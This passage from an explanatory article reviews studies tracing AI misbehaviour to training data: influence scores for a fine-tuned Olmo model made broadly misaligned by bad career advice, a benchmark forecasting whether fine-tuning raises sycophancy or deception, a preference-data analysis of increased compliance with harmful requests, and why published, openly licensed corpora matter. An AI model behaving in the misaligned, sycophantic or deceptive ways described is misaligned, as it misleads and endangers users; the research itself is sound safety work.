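Two studies from September 2026 link misalignment to particular fine-tuning data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. They estimated each example's influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each comparison.

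Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing the examples that a harm classifier rated worst barely changed the rate, so the influence scores captured some property that the classifier missed and the researchers couldn't identify. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more plainly wrong, but selecting examples by those traits worked less well than using influence scores. Scores from one model also worked less well on another, so a list of dangerous examples for Olmo may not work for Llama.

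In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for predicting, before any training, whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, such as sycophancy or deception. In their method, a language model reads part of the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and the system uses that report to rate how strongly and how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these two ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already shows it. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it didn't, the method ranked them correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 65 percent for leading language models asked directly.

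Filtering real chat data with these forecasts reduced misaligned choices on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended conversations, the benefit was unclear.

Neither method is close to working on pretraining. Paulo and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on a few thousand examples, nearly all of them harmful, whereas harmful text in a pretraining corpus is spread thinly across billions of documents. Checking the scores would also be expensive. One run in the experiments on text about AI cost about $35,000, so a comparison that needs 12 runs would cost about $420,000. Unlearning, as in the Georgia Tech study, is a cheaper but less direct check.

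Chen and colleagues' method can't be applied to pretraining as it stands, because one of its four inputs is the model's behavior before training, and before pretraining there is no model to test. They suggest forecasting from early checkpoints instead. They also fitted their statistical model to the results of many finished fine-tuning runs, so a pretraining version would need many runs on different corpora. Small models might make that practical. Ai2 pretrained its smallest Olmicro model in about a day on eight graphics processors, and that model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance.

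Preference data may be a more practical target for now. Ai2 describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, investigated why preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred reply complied and the rejected one discouraged the model from answering. It also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change researchers would be unlikely to test for.

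### What the licence adds

The Olmo studies were possible only because the training text was published. They didn't require an open licence, and most of the text came from web pages without one. Talkie's training text is free to use but unpublished, so outsiders can't trace the model's behaviour to it.

A corpus's licence affects whether the text stays available. Copyright complaints led to takedowns of the Pile, the corpus used to train GPT-J and the Pythia models that many interpretability researchers use. Merullo's GPT-J counts came from an index of the Pile. If a corpus is taken down while the model's weights stay online, only people with a copy can check such counts. If only part of it is removed, counts from the remaining text no longer match what the model was trained on.

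A host could keep a corpus private and let outsiders search it, which would be enough for a tool like OLMoTrace. But researchers need the text itself for retraining, the best test of whether a document caused a behaviour. An open licence lets them copy the text and share it with their additions. This is why Sindlinger and colleagues could release 10 billion tokens of Common Corpus with the grammar of each sentence marked, and why the Common Pile's builders could publish their full training mix.

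These rights depend on accurate licence checks. If licence laundering has let a copyrighted work into a permissioned corpus, the work's owner can still demand its removal. Liu and colleagues also warn that their tool can expose personal information and toxic text as well as copyrighted work, and even a valid open licence deals only with the copyright.
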